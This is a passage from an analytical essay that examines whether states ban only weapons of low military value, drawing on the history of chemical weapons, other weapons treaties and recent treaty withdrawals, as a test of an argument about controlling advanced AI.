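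Halabja was one of 30 chemical attacks on population centres that Asadzade counts in the last phase of the war. In June 1987 Iraq had bombed the Iranian town of Sardasht with mustard gas, killing 130 people and injuring 8,000. Asadzade argues that Iraq turned to civilians because Iranian soldiers were becoming better protected and because it hoped to pressure Iran's leaders.

Iraq seems to have succeeded in making Iranians fear gas attacks on their cities. From February 1988 it fired 164 missiles of a new type, with a range of up to 650 kilometres, at Tehran and other large cities. They carried ordinary explosive, but people in Tehran feared that the next ones would carry gas, and some began to keep masks at home. Saddam also sent word through Arab governments that if Iran fought on, he would use weapons the Iranians had never considered. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then acting commander of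 Iran's armed forces, later recalled that even the leaders of the Revolutionary Guards showed signs of fear after Iraq's gas attack on Halabja. He said Iran could have done nothing if Iraq had done the same to Tabriz, a major city.

In July 1988, Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution that it had resisted for a year. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, explained the decision in a letter to officials. He wrote that his commanders had admitted they could not win soon, and he also cited Iraq's extensive use of chemical weapons and Iran's inability to neutralise them.

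This is unusually direct evidence, since the man who decided to stop the war cited gas as a reason. It needs some discounting because, after eight years of promising victory, Iran's leaders had an obvious motive to blame an illegal weapon for their failure. Asadzade himself lists other pressures, including a shortage of volunteers, a failing economy and a growing American naval and military presence in the Gulf.

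The threat to Iran's cities may also have been partly a bluff. The Iraq Survey Group reports that Iraq tested chemical warheads for its long-range missile in the spring of 1990, almost two years after the ceasefire. Iraq could perhaps have delivered gas to Tehran in 1988 by some other means, but Iran's leaders were reacting to what they imagined Iraq could do, based on Halabja. Like readers of the air-power theorists in the 1920s, they judged gas by the effect they expected it to have on a city.

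### Gas and Iraq's other advantages

Meselson did not deny that gas could have worked locally, especially by frightening the Guards and the volunteer militia, but he thought it had little to do with the result. Iran's purges had wrecked its officer corps, and Iraq had far more usable tanks, guns and aircraft. Iran was short of money and internationally isolated, so it could not replace what it lost, while loans, grants and oil revenue kept Iraq supplied. Iranian defence spending fell by more than half between 1984 and 1987, while Iraq's held steady. In the last stages of the war, Asadzade writes, the United States also gave Iraq imagery and maps of Iranian troop movements, supply sites and air defences.

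All this could explain why Iran was weak by 1988. Meselson's other reason is less convincing. He argued that gas must have had only a minor effect on the outcome because it caused a very small fraction of Iran's battle casualties. Yet in the same paper he wrote of the First World War that casualties were never an adequate measure of military effectiveness. They can overstate the effect of gas when it injures many people and wins nothing, and understate it when it injures relatively few and the rest run away.

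In a 1990 article that the US Department of Defense (1996) released in condensed form among its Gulf War papers, Andrew Rathmell argued that gas helped Iraq, although he thought an equal weight of explosive would probably have injured more people. He thought gas mattered because it stopped Iran from massing troops for its long-promised "final offensive" and ruined the morale of men with little protection. He called the belief that gas had little military value "Eurocentric", meaning that people had generalised from wars between well-equipped armies.

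His argument fits what Iraqis said at the time. According to one military specialist in Baghdad, they defended the use of gas by saying that however many Iranians they killed, more kept coming. Iraq already had plenty of artillery for killing people in the open. If a few gas bombs could make an assembly area unusable or drive soldiers out of a trench, they did something the artillery had failed to do.

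According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam believed that chemical weapons had halted Iran's ground offensives. The group itself wrote that gas had helped turn back human-wave attacks "when all other methods failed" and had given Iraq time to regroup. It relied partly on the accounts of Iraqi officials, who had reason to justify the weapon.

The two battles for al-Faw offer the best available comparison. In 1986 Iraq used mustard and tabun there and caused thousands of casualties, but failed to dislodge the Iranians. In 1988 it used mustard and nerve agent on the same peninsula and won in a day and a half. Iraq used gas both times, so gas alone cannot explain the difference. By 1988 Iraq had larger forces and better intelligence, and the Iranians were fewer and more tired. But Iraq had also learned to use gas more skilfully, so the comparison doesn't rule out a large contribution from gas.

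More detailed records might show whether gas caused the collapse. If it did, Iranian units that were gassed should have broken sooner than neighbouring units under the same bombardment and ground attack, and units with working masks should have held longer than units without them. Timing would also help, since gas could not have caused the defeat of a line that was already giving way before the first gas shell arrived. The claims that gas prevented offensives are harder to check. Confirming them would require Iranian planning papers showing that commanders cancelled or scattered an attack because they expected gas.

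Until such records are available, the most defensible reading is that gas helped Iraq considerably in particular battles and contributed to Iran's decision to stop fighting. We don't know whether Iraq would have won the battles of 1988 without gas. Meselson's list of Iraqi advantages suggests that it might have, perhaps more slowly and with heavier losses.

### Static fronts and unprotected targets

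Devereaux argues on ACOUP that gas is useful only as a weapon of terror or when two "static-system" armies fight each other, which would explain why it helped Iraq. He says these armies dig in because they lack the money or training for the modern system of dispersal and rapid manoeuvre, or because their rulers fear coups and won't trust junior officers to act alone.

Iraq's army fits the description, and its president even told his pilots how to fly. In the 1980s it did not have the modern system as an alternative to gas. In 1991 an American-led coalition that used the modern system drove it out of Kuwait. By Devereaux's figures, 292 coalition soldiers and more than 25,000 Iraqis were killed.

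The offensives of 1988 fit the rule slightly less well, because Iraq was moving quickly and still found gas useful. But its targets were in fixed positions and badly protected, so the condition of the target may matter more than the attacker's style of fighting. Meselson's survey of earlier wars also suggests this. The forces attacked with gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, in China from 1938 to 1942 and in Yemen in the 1960s all lacked masks at first.

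Gas has been useful against rebels for similar reasons. Rathmell noted that when Iraq used it against the Kurds in late 1988, Kurdish guerrillas fled their territory for the first time in decades. In March 1991 Iraq used nerve agent and tear gas against a Shi'a uprising around Najaf and Karbala, and the Iraq Survey Group judged that this helped crush the revolt.

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria followed this pattern in the civil war that began in 2011. It gassed both military and civilian targets, but Devereaux notes that most were civilian. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin struck the rebel-held Ghouta suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. The American government put the death toll at more than 1,400. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under the threat of American air strikes and handed over its declared stockpile, but its forces continued to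 drop chlorine from helicopters.

One of those attacks hit Douma, the last rebel-held town in Ghouta, on 7 April 2018. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings, killing 43 people. Syria denied it. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave the day after the attack, but they were already surrounded and under heavy bombardment, so nobody can say how much the gas contributed to their decision. But chlorine is useful to a government trying to empty a town because it sinks into the cellars where people hide from bombs, as the gas did at Halabja.

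Ukraine is a harder case for Devereaux's argument because Russia is a major military power. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russian forces of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, probably to force Ukrainian troops out of fortified positions. Russia denied it. In reports from 2024 and 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from Ukrainian trenches contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not say who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russian use of chloropicrin had become widespread, with drones dropping it into trenches to drive soldiers out so that Russian troops could shoot them. The Dutch defence minister attributed at least three Ukrainian deaths directly to the chemicals, in a war that had killed tens of thousands of soldiers.

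The front in Ukraine was mostly static in those years, as Devereaux's rule would predict. But the Russian method doesn't fit the choice he poses between a ton of gas and a ton of explosive. Although a small grenade of irritant does little damage alone, it makes other weapons more effective by driving people out of cover that bullets and fragments cannot penetrate.

The United States did much the same in Vietnam, where, Meselson writes, its forces combined CS with conventional munitions against people without masks. American forces had plenty of other weapons. Devereaux's essay leaves out non-lethal agents, so Vietnam does not contradict it, but Vietnam does make it harder to extend his conclusion to every weapon that the Convention bans.

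The first premise of the argument about AI, that gas had little military value, is therefore true only for some states. It holds for a rich army fighting another army with good masks, but it was false for Iraq fighting Iranian volunteers in 1984 and probably for Assad fighting besieged towns.

This does not necessarily weaken the argument. If states readily renounce only the weapons they can do without, we would expect those that got the most from gas to be reluctant to give it up, as Iraq and Syria were. Iraq destroyed its hidden stockpile in 1991, after losing a war and while under sanctions, and the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam meant to start again once the sanctions ended. Syria signed the Convention to avoid an attack and then violated it.

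## Other explanations for restraint: fear of retaliation and moral condemnation

Iraq had good reason to expect that gas would pay. Few Iranian soldiers had working masks, Iran had little ability to reply in kind, and foreign governments did not punish Iraq. The Reagan administration largely played the attacks down, as the political scientist Richard Price recalled in an article for The American Legion (2013). The war therefore can't tell us which of these conditions usually holds armies back. Each one points to a different explanation for why states have so seldom used gas since 1918:

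- Gas has little military value. If this is the main reason, armies should leave gas alone when the enemy has good masks and use it when the enemy has none, whatever the law says.
- States fear retaliation in kind. They should then hold back against any enemy that has gas, and use it against enemies without gas whenever it would help.
- Gas is taboo, meaning that governments and the public regard its use as shameful and unlawful. States should then sometimes hold back even when gas would help and the enemy could not reply, and those that break the rule should hide it or make excuses.

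The usual test of these explanations is Europe in the Second World War, where both sides held large stocks of chemical weapons. Germany murdered people with gas in its camps, but neither side used gas against the other in battle.

### Europe, 1939–1945

A shortage of gas cannot explain the restraint, at least in the later years of the war. According to *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare*, by the US Army colonel Terry Weekly (1988), the warring states had more than half a million tons of chemical weapons ready by 1945. Only Germany had nerve agents, and the Allies did not discover this until April 1945. Both sides kept gas close to the fighting, which led to accidental releases. At Bari in Italy, a German bomber hit a supply ship carrying 100 tons of mustard gas bombs, and the gas killed 83 people and injured 617. At Anzio, a German shell struck an American gas dump and the gas drifted towards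 the German lines. The American commander quickly sent word to his opponent that the release was unintentional.

Meselson thought that fear of retaliation could not fully explain the restraint, because military staffs had seldom asked to use gas. He cites two documents from 1944 and 1945. When Churchill asked his Joint Planning Staff whether gas would help against the launch sites of the V-1 flying bombs then hitting England, the planners answered that it was "unlikely to be any more effective than bombing with high explosives". After the war, General Hermann Ochsner, who had commanded Germany's chemical troops, told British interrogators that the Germans had not thought gas useful compared with other munitions. Ochsner had no professional motive to understate the value of his own branch, though as a prisoner he might have wanted to play down any plans for gas warfare.

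Weekly gives a different account of the British planners' advice, in which they opposed gas mainly because it would probably start chemical warfare all over Europe. Churchill was unhappy with this and on 6 July 1944 told his staff to think again. He would use gas only if it were "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. But he wanted a cold-blooded calculation of how using it would benefit Britain, and he suggested drenching the cities of the Ruhr. The New York Review of Books quotes him as calling it "absurd to consider morality on this topic", since everyone now bombed open cities. It says his advisers talked him out of using gas by warning of the likely consequences, including chemical bombing in return.

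Meselson and Weekly may be describing different papers, but the two reasons are also compatible. If gas would do no more damage than explosives, even a modest risk of German gas attacks outweighed the benefit of using it. Churchill also weighed the benefit against the risk, which he was prepared to accept if gas would shorten the war by a year.

Churchill in 1942 and Roosevelt in 1943 also publicly threatened retaliation. Meselson points out that both threatened massive attacks on or near population centres, not gas on the battlefield. The New York Review of Books adds that the Allies were ready to drop hundreds of tons of phosgene and mustard on German cities within 48 hours of an attack. The threat to cities had more force than a threat to troops would have had. According to Weekly, Germany issued over 28 million masks to its people, enough for only about a third of them. Gas could therefore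 frighten the German government even if it was a poor weapon against the German army.

How much fear of retaliation restrained the Axis is hard to establish. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, writes that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. But he also gives reasons unrelated to retaliation. When the war began, many of Germany's newest agents were not yet in a form it could deliver. Its early victories with conventional weapons made gas seem less necessary, and raw materials were running short. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, says only that the Axis states were "presumably" deterred.

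Allied records show fear of retaliation, doubts about gas and, at least in Roosevelt's case, moral objections. Churchill plainly felt little of the taboo against gas. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald ask why governments feared retaliation with gas so much more than retaliation with other weapons. Both sides burned cities and sank merchant ships, knowing that the other could do the same. Price and Tannenwald conclude that something had already set gas apart as a threshold.

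### Reciprocity in other wars

The political scientist James Morrow has studied retaliation across a much larger set of cases. His data cover all interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, according to The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War*. He divided each war into pairs of opposing states and rated how well each state complied with the laws of war on nine issues, such as the treatment of prisoners. Morrow and Jo (2006) reported that one side's conduct tended to follow the other's, and that treaties strengthened this tendency by clarifying what counted as a violation. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

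Chemical and biological weapons had the best record of compliance of the nine issues. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, contrasts the chemical weapons treaties, which states have generally followed, with limits on attacking civilians, which have generally failed. He also found less compliance on issues where individuals could more easily break the rules. This would help explain the good record on gas, since a soldier acting alone can shoot a prisoner but cannot order a gas bombardment.

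The law professor Eric Posner writes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a government obeys a rule if the enemy's retaliation would hurt it more than cheating would help it. It breaks the rule if it would be better off even with both sides cheating. This partly answers Price and Tannenwald's question about bombing. Britain could hope to win an exchange of ordinary bombs, but neither side had much reason to expect to win an exchange of gas between well-masked armies. Retaliation deterred the use of gas more easily than bombing because there was less to gain from starting.

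Morrow's data cannot show why states complied, however. If two states both refrain from using gas, their restraint will look reciprocal whether they feared each other, thought gas useless or were ashamed to use it. Most armies also had no gas, so some of the compliance required no restraint.

### When the enemy could not reply

The explanations are easier to separate when the target has no gas, or too little to matter.

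| Case | Could the target reply in kind? | Would gas have helped? | Lethal gas in battle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and the Western Allies, 1939–45 | Yes | Little against masked troops, perhaps more at Dunkirk and on D-Day | No |
| United States against Japan, 1944–45 | No, according to Price and Tannenwald | Yes, against caves and tunnels | No |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes | Yes |
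| Japan against China, from 1937 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| France in Indochina and Algeria | No | Unclear | No |

The use of gas against Ethiopia, China and Iran fits two explanations equally well, because the victims had neither masks to protect them nor gas to retaliate with. Weekly wrote that nobody since the First World War had used gas against a country with a credible chemical arsenal. Meselson observed that the victims in these same wars at first lacked masks. Neither fact shows that the other is irrelevant.

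The Pacific war is the strongest evidence for the taboo. Japanese troops had dug into caves and tunnels that were hard to reach with explosives. The United States tested gas against such defences, and Price and Tannenwald report that even the most cautious evaluators concluded it would work. Planners considered using it on Iwo Jima and in the invasion of Japan but rejected it. According to The New York Review of Books, Roosevelt refused to use gas first because he was convinced it was barbaric.

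But some risk of retaliation remained. Germany fought on until May 1945, and using gas on Iwo Jima that February might have started a gas war in Europe. The United States then had only about three months of war against Japan alone. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, did propose using gas against the Japanese in 1945. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, takes his proposal as evidence that a taboo can stop restraining a person when it conflicts with another norm. Japan surrendered before an invasion could test how firmly the US government as a whole would have kept to the taboo.

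Price and Tannenwald list further wars in which a state refrained from using chemical weapons although it did not have to fear retaliation in kind, including the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. These cases are weaker evidence, partly because American forces used tear gas widely in Vietnam and the United States accused the Soviet Union of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan. A case is evidence for a taboo only if there is also some sign that commanders expected lethal gas to help, as they did in the Pacific.

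Conversely, the taboo explanation has to account for the gas attacks on Ethiopia and Iran. Price and Tannenwald argue that the prohibition developed among states that considered themselves civilised and gave other states less protection. Italy defended itself by saying that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics that they lived on "a civilized continent" and might see the matter differently. These statements show how the offenders justified themselves, but the victims' lack of gas masks explains more simply why they were chosen. And if the rule did not protect colonial enemies, it is odd that France did not use gas in Algeria, unless the rule had widened by then.

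### How gas became taboo

Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, follows the moral arguments over gas from the Hague conferences to the Convention of 1993. His argument, which he also makes with Tannenwald, starts from the point that low military value can explain why an army does not use a weapon, but not why governments would bother to outlaw it. Early tanks broke down constantly, and armies responded by building better tanks. Nobody proposed a treaty against weapons merely because they performed poorly. Armies also never agreed that gas was useless, and their own experts often rated it favourably.

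The cruelty of gas did not make a ban inevitable. Price told BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* that the novel *All Quiet on the Western Front* singled out tanks, not gas, for special dread (though the book does contain a gas attack). Mutual advantage wasn't enough to ensure restraint either. Price and Tannenwald observe that the armies of the First World War would all have gained by jointly giving up machine guns, but none tried.

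On one account, the ban came about largely through a series of accidents. Delegates at The Hague accepted the 1899 declaration on gas shells mainly because no such shells existed yet and they thought it unimportant. The declaration failed to prevent gas warfare in 1915, but it set a precedent. In the 1920s, chemical manufacturers who wanted tariffs and military gas departments that wanted to survive peacetime cuts publicly warned of the terrible power of future gas weapons. People believed them, opponents of gas repeated the warnings, and public fear turned into pressure for a ban. By 1926, members of the American Chemical Warfare Service were offering much calmer assessments, and the president of the American Chemical Society was blaming the public's feelings on hysteria and propaganda.

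Chance also helped at the Washington conference of 1921–22. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban against expert advice, but he would have settled for ordinary limits if other delegations had resisted strongly. They did not, because they believed the ban only repeated earlier promises and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. Three years later, the arms-trade conference at Geneva decided it had no authority to create a new rule against gas, so its delegates presented the Geneva Protocol as confirming an old one. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed without the 1899 declaration as a precedent.

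The change in how states defended gas suggests that the rule against it grew stronger. In 1915 the Germans said that chlorine was no crueller than blowing men to pieces. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that it would force Americans to bayonet and shell enemies whom they could otherwise blind for an hour and disarm. Iraq made no such argument in the 1980s. It did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and then said that it supported the general prohibition but had a right to defend itself. This behaviour fits the taboo explanation, although the taboo did not stop Iraq from using gas.

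The nuclear taboo formed in the opposite order, with condemnation following use. Price and Tannenwald note that many Americans supported the atomic bombing of Japan, and that its planners saw it as a continuation of the firebombing. Truman later recoiled from using the bomb again. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to make small nuclear weapons as usable as any others, but in 1953 they found that public opinion was against this. Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, gives much of the credit for the taboo to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons. A legal rule against gas existed before the modern weapon did, and Price and Tannenwald think this may be the main reason that opponents of gas succeeded.

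### What the stigma did to the weapon

Weekly writes that many soldiers thought gas an affront to the art and honour of their profession and doubted that it worked. In *Cooperation under Fire*, Jeffrey Legro (1995) built a theory on such attitudes, using German, British, American and Soviet documents to argue that military culture, an armed force's settled beliefs about how it ought to fight, shaped what governments wanted and whether restraint lasted. An army that expected to win with guns, tanks and aircraft would see gas as an extra load to transport.

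Price and Tannenwald accept that military habits and the extra work of supplying gas kept armies unprepared for it. But they ask why those obstacles were decisive, since armed forces often resist new weapons but rarely leave them entirely unused. They think stigma made the difference by keeping gas from becoming a standard weapon between the wars, so when war came, armies lacked the preparation that might have made it worth using.

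Some of the timing supports these explanations. In 1918 the main armies already had good masks and still planned to use more gas. But Weekly describes Britain and the United States as entering the Second World War with very little chemical capability. Better protection can't account for much of that decline. Law and public opinion might explain it, but so might tight budgets and the new interest in mobile warfare.

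Churchill suspected that moral distaste had coloured his planners' estimates of gas. He demanded that "sensible people" study it, and not the "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists" he kept running across. His angry remark does not prove that he was right, but the assessments historians cite as evidence of gas's low value did come from officers in institutions that disliked it.

Defenders of the low-value explanation can reasonably reply that, whatever its effect in peacetime, stigma did not stop governments from making gas once they were at war. The United States opened 13 new plants within three years, and by mid-1943 German factories could produce up to 12,000 tons of agents a month. Lack of preparation therefore explains restraint in 1940 better than it explains restraint in 1944. The search for better agents also continued despite the stigma, but by Meselson's account decades of work produced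 nothing that could defeat good protection.

Those who explain restraint by the low military value of gas can accept that it would have been useful at Dunkirk or on a Pacific island. An army has to decide whether to train, supply and transport chemical units for a whole war, and a few good opportunities may not justify the effort. Price and Tannenwald claim only that the norm was a necessary part of the pattern, which is easier to defend than the claim that it produced the pattern alone.

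By discouraging the use of gas, masks and fear of retaliation also helped to strengthen the taboo against it. In an essay carried by Bunk, a history website, Price says that states at first broke the taboo more than they honoured it, and that a tradition of non-use was perhaps the most important source of its later strength. Each war without gas made its use look more abnormal, whatever the reasons for not using it. Officers then had less reason to train with gas or plan around it, which made it less useful in the next war.

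Stigma can also lower a weapon's value by prompting states to improve the alternatives. Price and Tannenwald argue that the United States once relied on nuclear weapons to save money on conventional forces, and that the norm against nuclear use later encouraged it to build precise conventional weapons instead. As those weapons improve, nuclear weapons are the better choice for fewer tasks, so their value over replacement, in Devereaux's terms, falls.

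The first premise of the argument about AI assumes that gas had little military value before the ban, and that this led states to ban it. The premise is weaker if prohibition itself helped to keep gas marginal, because the low value of a banned weapon would then not show that states ban only useless weapons. Prohibition probably had a modest effect on the value of gas, since masks limited that value however much states invested. It would matter more for a technology whose value depends heavily on investment by states.

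Advanced AI may be such a technology, but timing then matters. The Hague declaration of 1899 came before any army had built its plans around gas, whereas governments and companies already use AI and spend heavily on it. A ban on superintelligence, which does not yet exist, would be closer to the situation in 1899. Even that precedent is only partly encouraging, because the declaration failed in the first major war that tested it, and the rule against gas recovered partly because gas had not won that war for either side.

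## How well military value predicts which weapons are banned

Several scholars have looked for a pattern across all the weapons that states have tried to prohibit, since the history of gas alone cannot show whether states usually ban the weapons they can do without. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) quotes an early attempt, a 1928 study by M. W. Royse. Royse observed that the delegates at The Hague had kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes but condemned expanding bullets, which he thought inefficient, and balloons, which he thought useless. He concluded that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

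### Effectiveness among other factors

Crootof counts a ban as successful if states adopt it and it limits their use of the weapon. She finds that success is more likely when:

- the weapon causes more suffering than its military purpose requires;
- nobody can aim it at soldiers alone, or control its effects;
- it is ineffective;
- another weapon can do the same job;
- the ban is clear and narrow;
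- an earlier treaty or custom already restricts the weapon or a similar one;
- the public and campaigning organisations care about it;
- enough states commit themselves, including those that make and use the weapon.

The third and fourth items together come close to Devereaux's value over replacement, since an army can easily give up an effective weapon if something else works as well. Crootof finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, the only means of doing what they did. But she argues that states do sometimes give up effective weapons. She offers anti-personnel mines as a possible example and gas as a clearer one, because gas has proved useful in many situations and the ban on it is still among the strongest.

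Sean Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, reads the history of gas the other way in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015). He thinks gas never offered enough advantage to count as effective, and that this is why states agreed to restrict it quickly after 1918. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether the best-known weapons ban fits the rule. Both readings are defensible, because gas worked poorly against masked troops in 1918 but well against Iranian volunteers in 1984.

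Watts thinks effectiveness may be the most important of the six traits he examines. He distinguishes the power to win wars from what he calls access, the ability to reach enemies whom other weapons cannot. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons give access. Like gas, they cause terrible suffering and reach soldiers in bunkers, but Watts considers them far superior, partly because gas takes longer to act. Despite intense campaigns against incendiaries, the treaty rules only limit their use where civilians are concentrated, and armies may still use them against enemy soldiers. If states banned weapons based only on the suffering they cause, they would probably have banned both gas and incendiaries.

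The other traits Watts lists matter less here. Weapons resist regulation if they are already widely deployed, if field hospitals can treat the wounds they cause, or if they threaten the existing military order. The crossbow threatened mounted nobles, and a medieval church council banned it without effect. Notoriety makes a weapon easier to regulate, while novelty has had mixed results. Watts adds that politics, culture, timing and even personalities may matter more than any trait of the weapon itself.

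Lamberth and Scharre built on both accounts. In their framework, the balance between a weapon's military value and its horribleness determines what they call the desirability of arms control. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer version of the framework published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes explicit that each state weighs its wish to keep a weapon against its wish to deny it to enemies. High military value can therefore give states a reason to seek a ban as well as a reason to resist one. Britain, an island that depended on its navy, tried to outlaw submarines in 1899 and again after the First World War because they were dangerous to it. Both attempts failed because other states wanted to keep their submarines.

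### Rules that states could not keep

A ban that states want can still fail if it isn't feasible. Lamberth and Scharre divide feasibility, their second dimension, into four parts. States need to agree clearly on what they are giving up, be able to comply, and be able to tell whether others are complying. It also helps if only a few countries have to take part.

A complete ban has the advantage of being clear. "No gas" is easy to understand in the middle of a war, whereas a rule that allows a weapon against some targets but not others tends to erode. The United States and the Soviet Union did follow very complicated missile treaties, but only two parties had to agree, and the treaties limited what they built in peacetime rather than what they did in battle.

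The limits on bombing cities show how an accident can cause a rule to fail. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain tried to limit their attacks on each other to military targets. In August 1940, German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and all restraint ended. Crootof dates the collapse almost a year earlier, to the German air attack on Warsaw in September 1939. The two dates are compatible if fear of retaliation held Hitler back, as Lamberth and Scharre believe, because Poland had little ability to bomb Berlin.

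The rules on submarines were almost impossible to obey. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to make sure that a merchant ship's crew and passengers were safe before sinking the ship. But submarines depended on stealth and had no room for prisoners, and even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a submarine that surfaced. Nearly all the major naval powers accepted the rule, but according to Crootof, every state with submarines except Japan broke it in the Second World War.

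Verification is the hardest of the four conditions, according to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they ask why rivals so often spend heavily on weapons to reach an outcome they could have negotiated without that expense. They argue that each side must see enough of the other's forces to be sure it is complying, but whatever a state shows its rival may also help that rival in a war. For example, an inspector who comes to count missiles learns where they are and how well they are guarded. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, there is no treaty, even though both would prefer one. A Belfer Center seminar summary, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, adds that monitoring can reveal capabilities unrelated to the agreement.

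This obstacle is probably smaller for weapons of low value. An army that doesn't rely on gas risks little by opening its gas depots to inspectors, whereas an army that relies on hidden missiles may lose them if inspections reveal their locations to a rival. Low value would then make states both more willing to give up a weapon and less afraid of inspections. When a ban on a marginal weapon succeeded, it would be hard to tell which effect was responsible.

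Other causes of agreement are unrelated to the weapon. According to the New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, sometimes makes arms control possible between adversaries.

### The record

The table compares seven weapons or practices that states have restricted. "All five" refers to the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The entries on value are rough, and governments disagreed about several of them at the time.

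| Weapon | Judged value when banned | Great powers inside the treaty | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Low for armies with good alternatives, higher against people without masks | All five | Members destroyed the stockpiles they had declared; Syria used gas after joining |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Low, in the American view | All five, though China and France joined only in 1984 | The Soviet Union secretly kept its programme |
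| Blinding lasers (1995) | Modest, since lasers that dazzle for a time remain lawful | All five | No recorded violations by 2015 |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Disputed | Britain and France | Use and production fell sharply; five European members left in 2025–26 |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Considerable for the largest armies | Britain and France | Several states outside the treaty went on using them; Lithuania left in 2025 |
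| Submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning (1930, 1936) | High | Nearly all the major naval powers | Almost every navy with submarines broke the rule in the Second World War |
| Bombing of cities (1907, 1923) | Uncertain at first, then high | Most accepted the vague rule of 1907; none ratified the stricter rules of 1923 | Restraint collapsed in the Second World War |

The pattern broadly fits the weak version of the argument, in which military value matters a great deal but is not the only factor. All five great powers joined the bans on the three weapons of lowest value. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and Watts lists all three among the states that had invested most in these weapons. The rules on submarines and bombing, which covered the most valuable methods of war in the table, failed.

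The two failures also differ from the other cases in that they limited how states could use a weapon but left the weapon lawful. CNAS suggests that complete bans on military aircraft and submarines might have worked better, but when Britain proposed a ban on submarines, the other powers refused. They seem to have valued submarines too much to give them up, so they settled for a restriction that their crews could not follow.

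Biological weapons fit the pattern less well than the table suggests. The United States gave up its programme unilaterally after concluding that such weapons had limited military effectiveness, and the 1972 convention then banned developing, making and stockpiling them. Christopher Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, notes that the Soviet Union joined the convention but kept its programme, which Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992. Ford adds that Russia still has a programme, over which the United States sanctioned three Russian research institutes in August 2020. This is one government's accusation against a rival, since Ford was the most senior American arms control official until shortly before he wrote the paper.

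One great power thus judged biological weapons to be of little use, while the Soviet Union thought them worth a large and illegal effort. The convention had no inspectors who might have discovered the Soviet program. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. One side's belief that the weapons had little value was enough to get the treaty signed, but not enough to make both sides keep it. This counts against the strong version of the argument, because the Soviet leaders evidently did not think they were renouncing something useless. It also makes the convention a weaker precedent for banning a weapon that states want.

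Mines are the best example for people who think public pressure can overcome military value. Campaigns against them began in the late 1960s and early 1970s and at first achieved nothing. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 was, according to the Red Cross, the first treaty in which states agreed to ban a weapon in widespread use. It had 161 members by 2015. The United States stayed out, partly because of the minefields between North and South Korea. Crootof was impressed that even the United States promised in 2014 to stop making and acquiring the mines that the treaty bans.

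The United States dropped that promise in 2020 and restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 it agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. It had been sending Ukraine cluster munitions since 2023. In both cases it was helping an army short of men and shells to hold a long front against Russia.

### Leaving the treaties when war seems near

If states ban only weapons they can do without, we would expect them to leave a ban when they come to need the weapon. Since 2025 several European governments have done so. On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Later that month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Convention, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. In April Finland announced that it planned to leave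 too. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, Finland left in January 2026 and Poland left in February.

Ukraine could not withdraw from the Mine Ban Convention, because the treaty does not let a member leave while it is fighting a war. In July 2025, Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not provide for.

The mines had hardly changed since these countries joined, but the chance that they would have to stop a Russian army on their own territory had grown. Military value in this sense depends on which state has the weapon and which enemy it faces, and it can rise quickly. Many of the treaty's other members have no hostile neighbour and gave up little by joining, so the number of members is weaker evidence of the norm's strength than it appears. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay in the treaty,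 which shows that a shared threat does not always lead to the same decision, though its short, remote border may have made the choice easier.

No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, although members may withdraw on 90 days' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. The five governments that left the mine treaty have stayed in this one, which is informative because they are preparing for the same war with Russia in both cases. They stayed even after Dutch and German intelligence services accused Russia of widespread chemical attacks in Ukraine.

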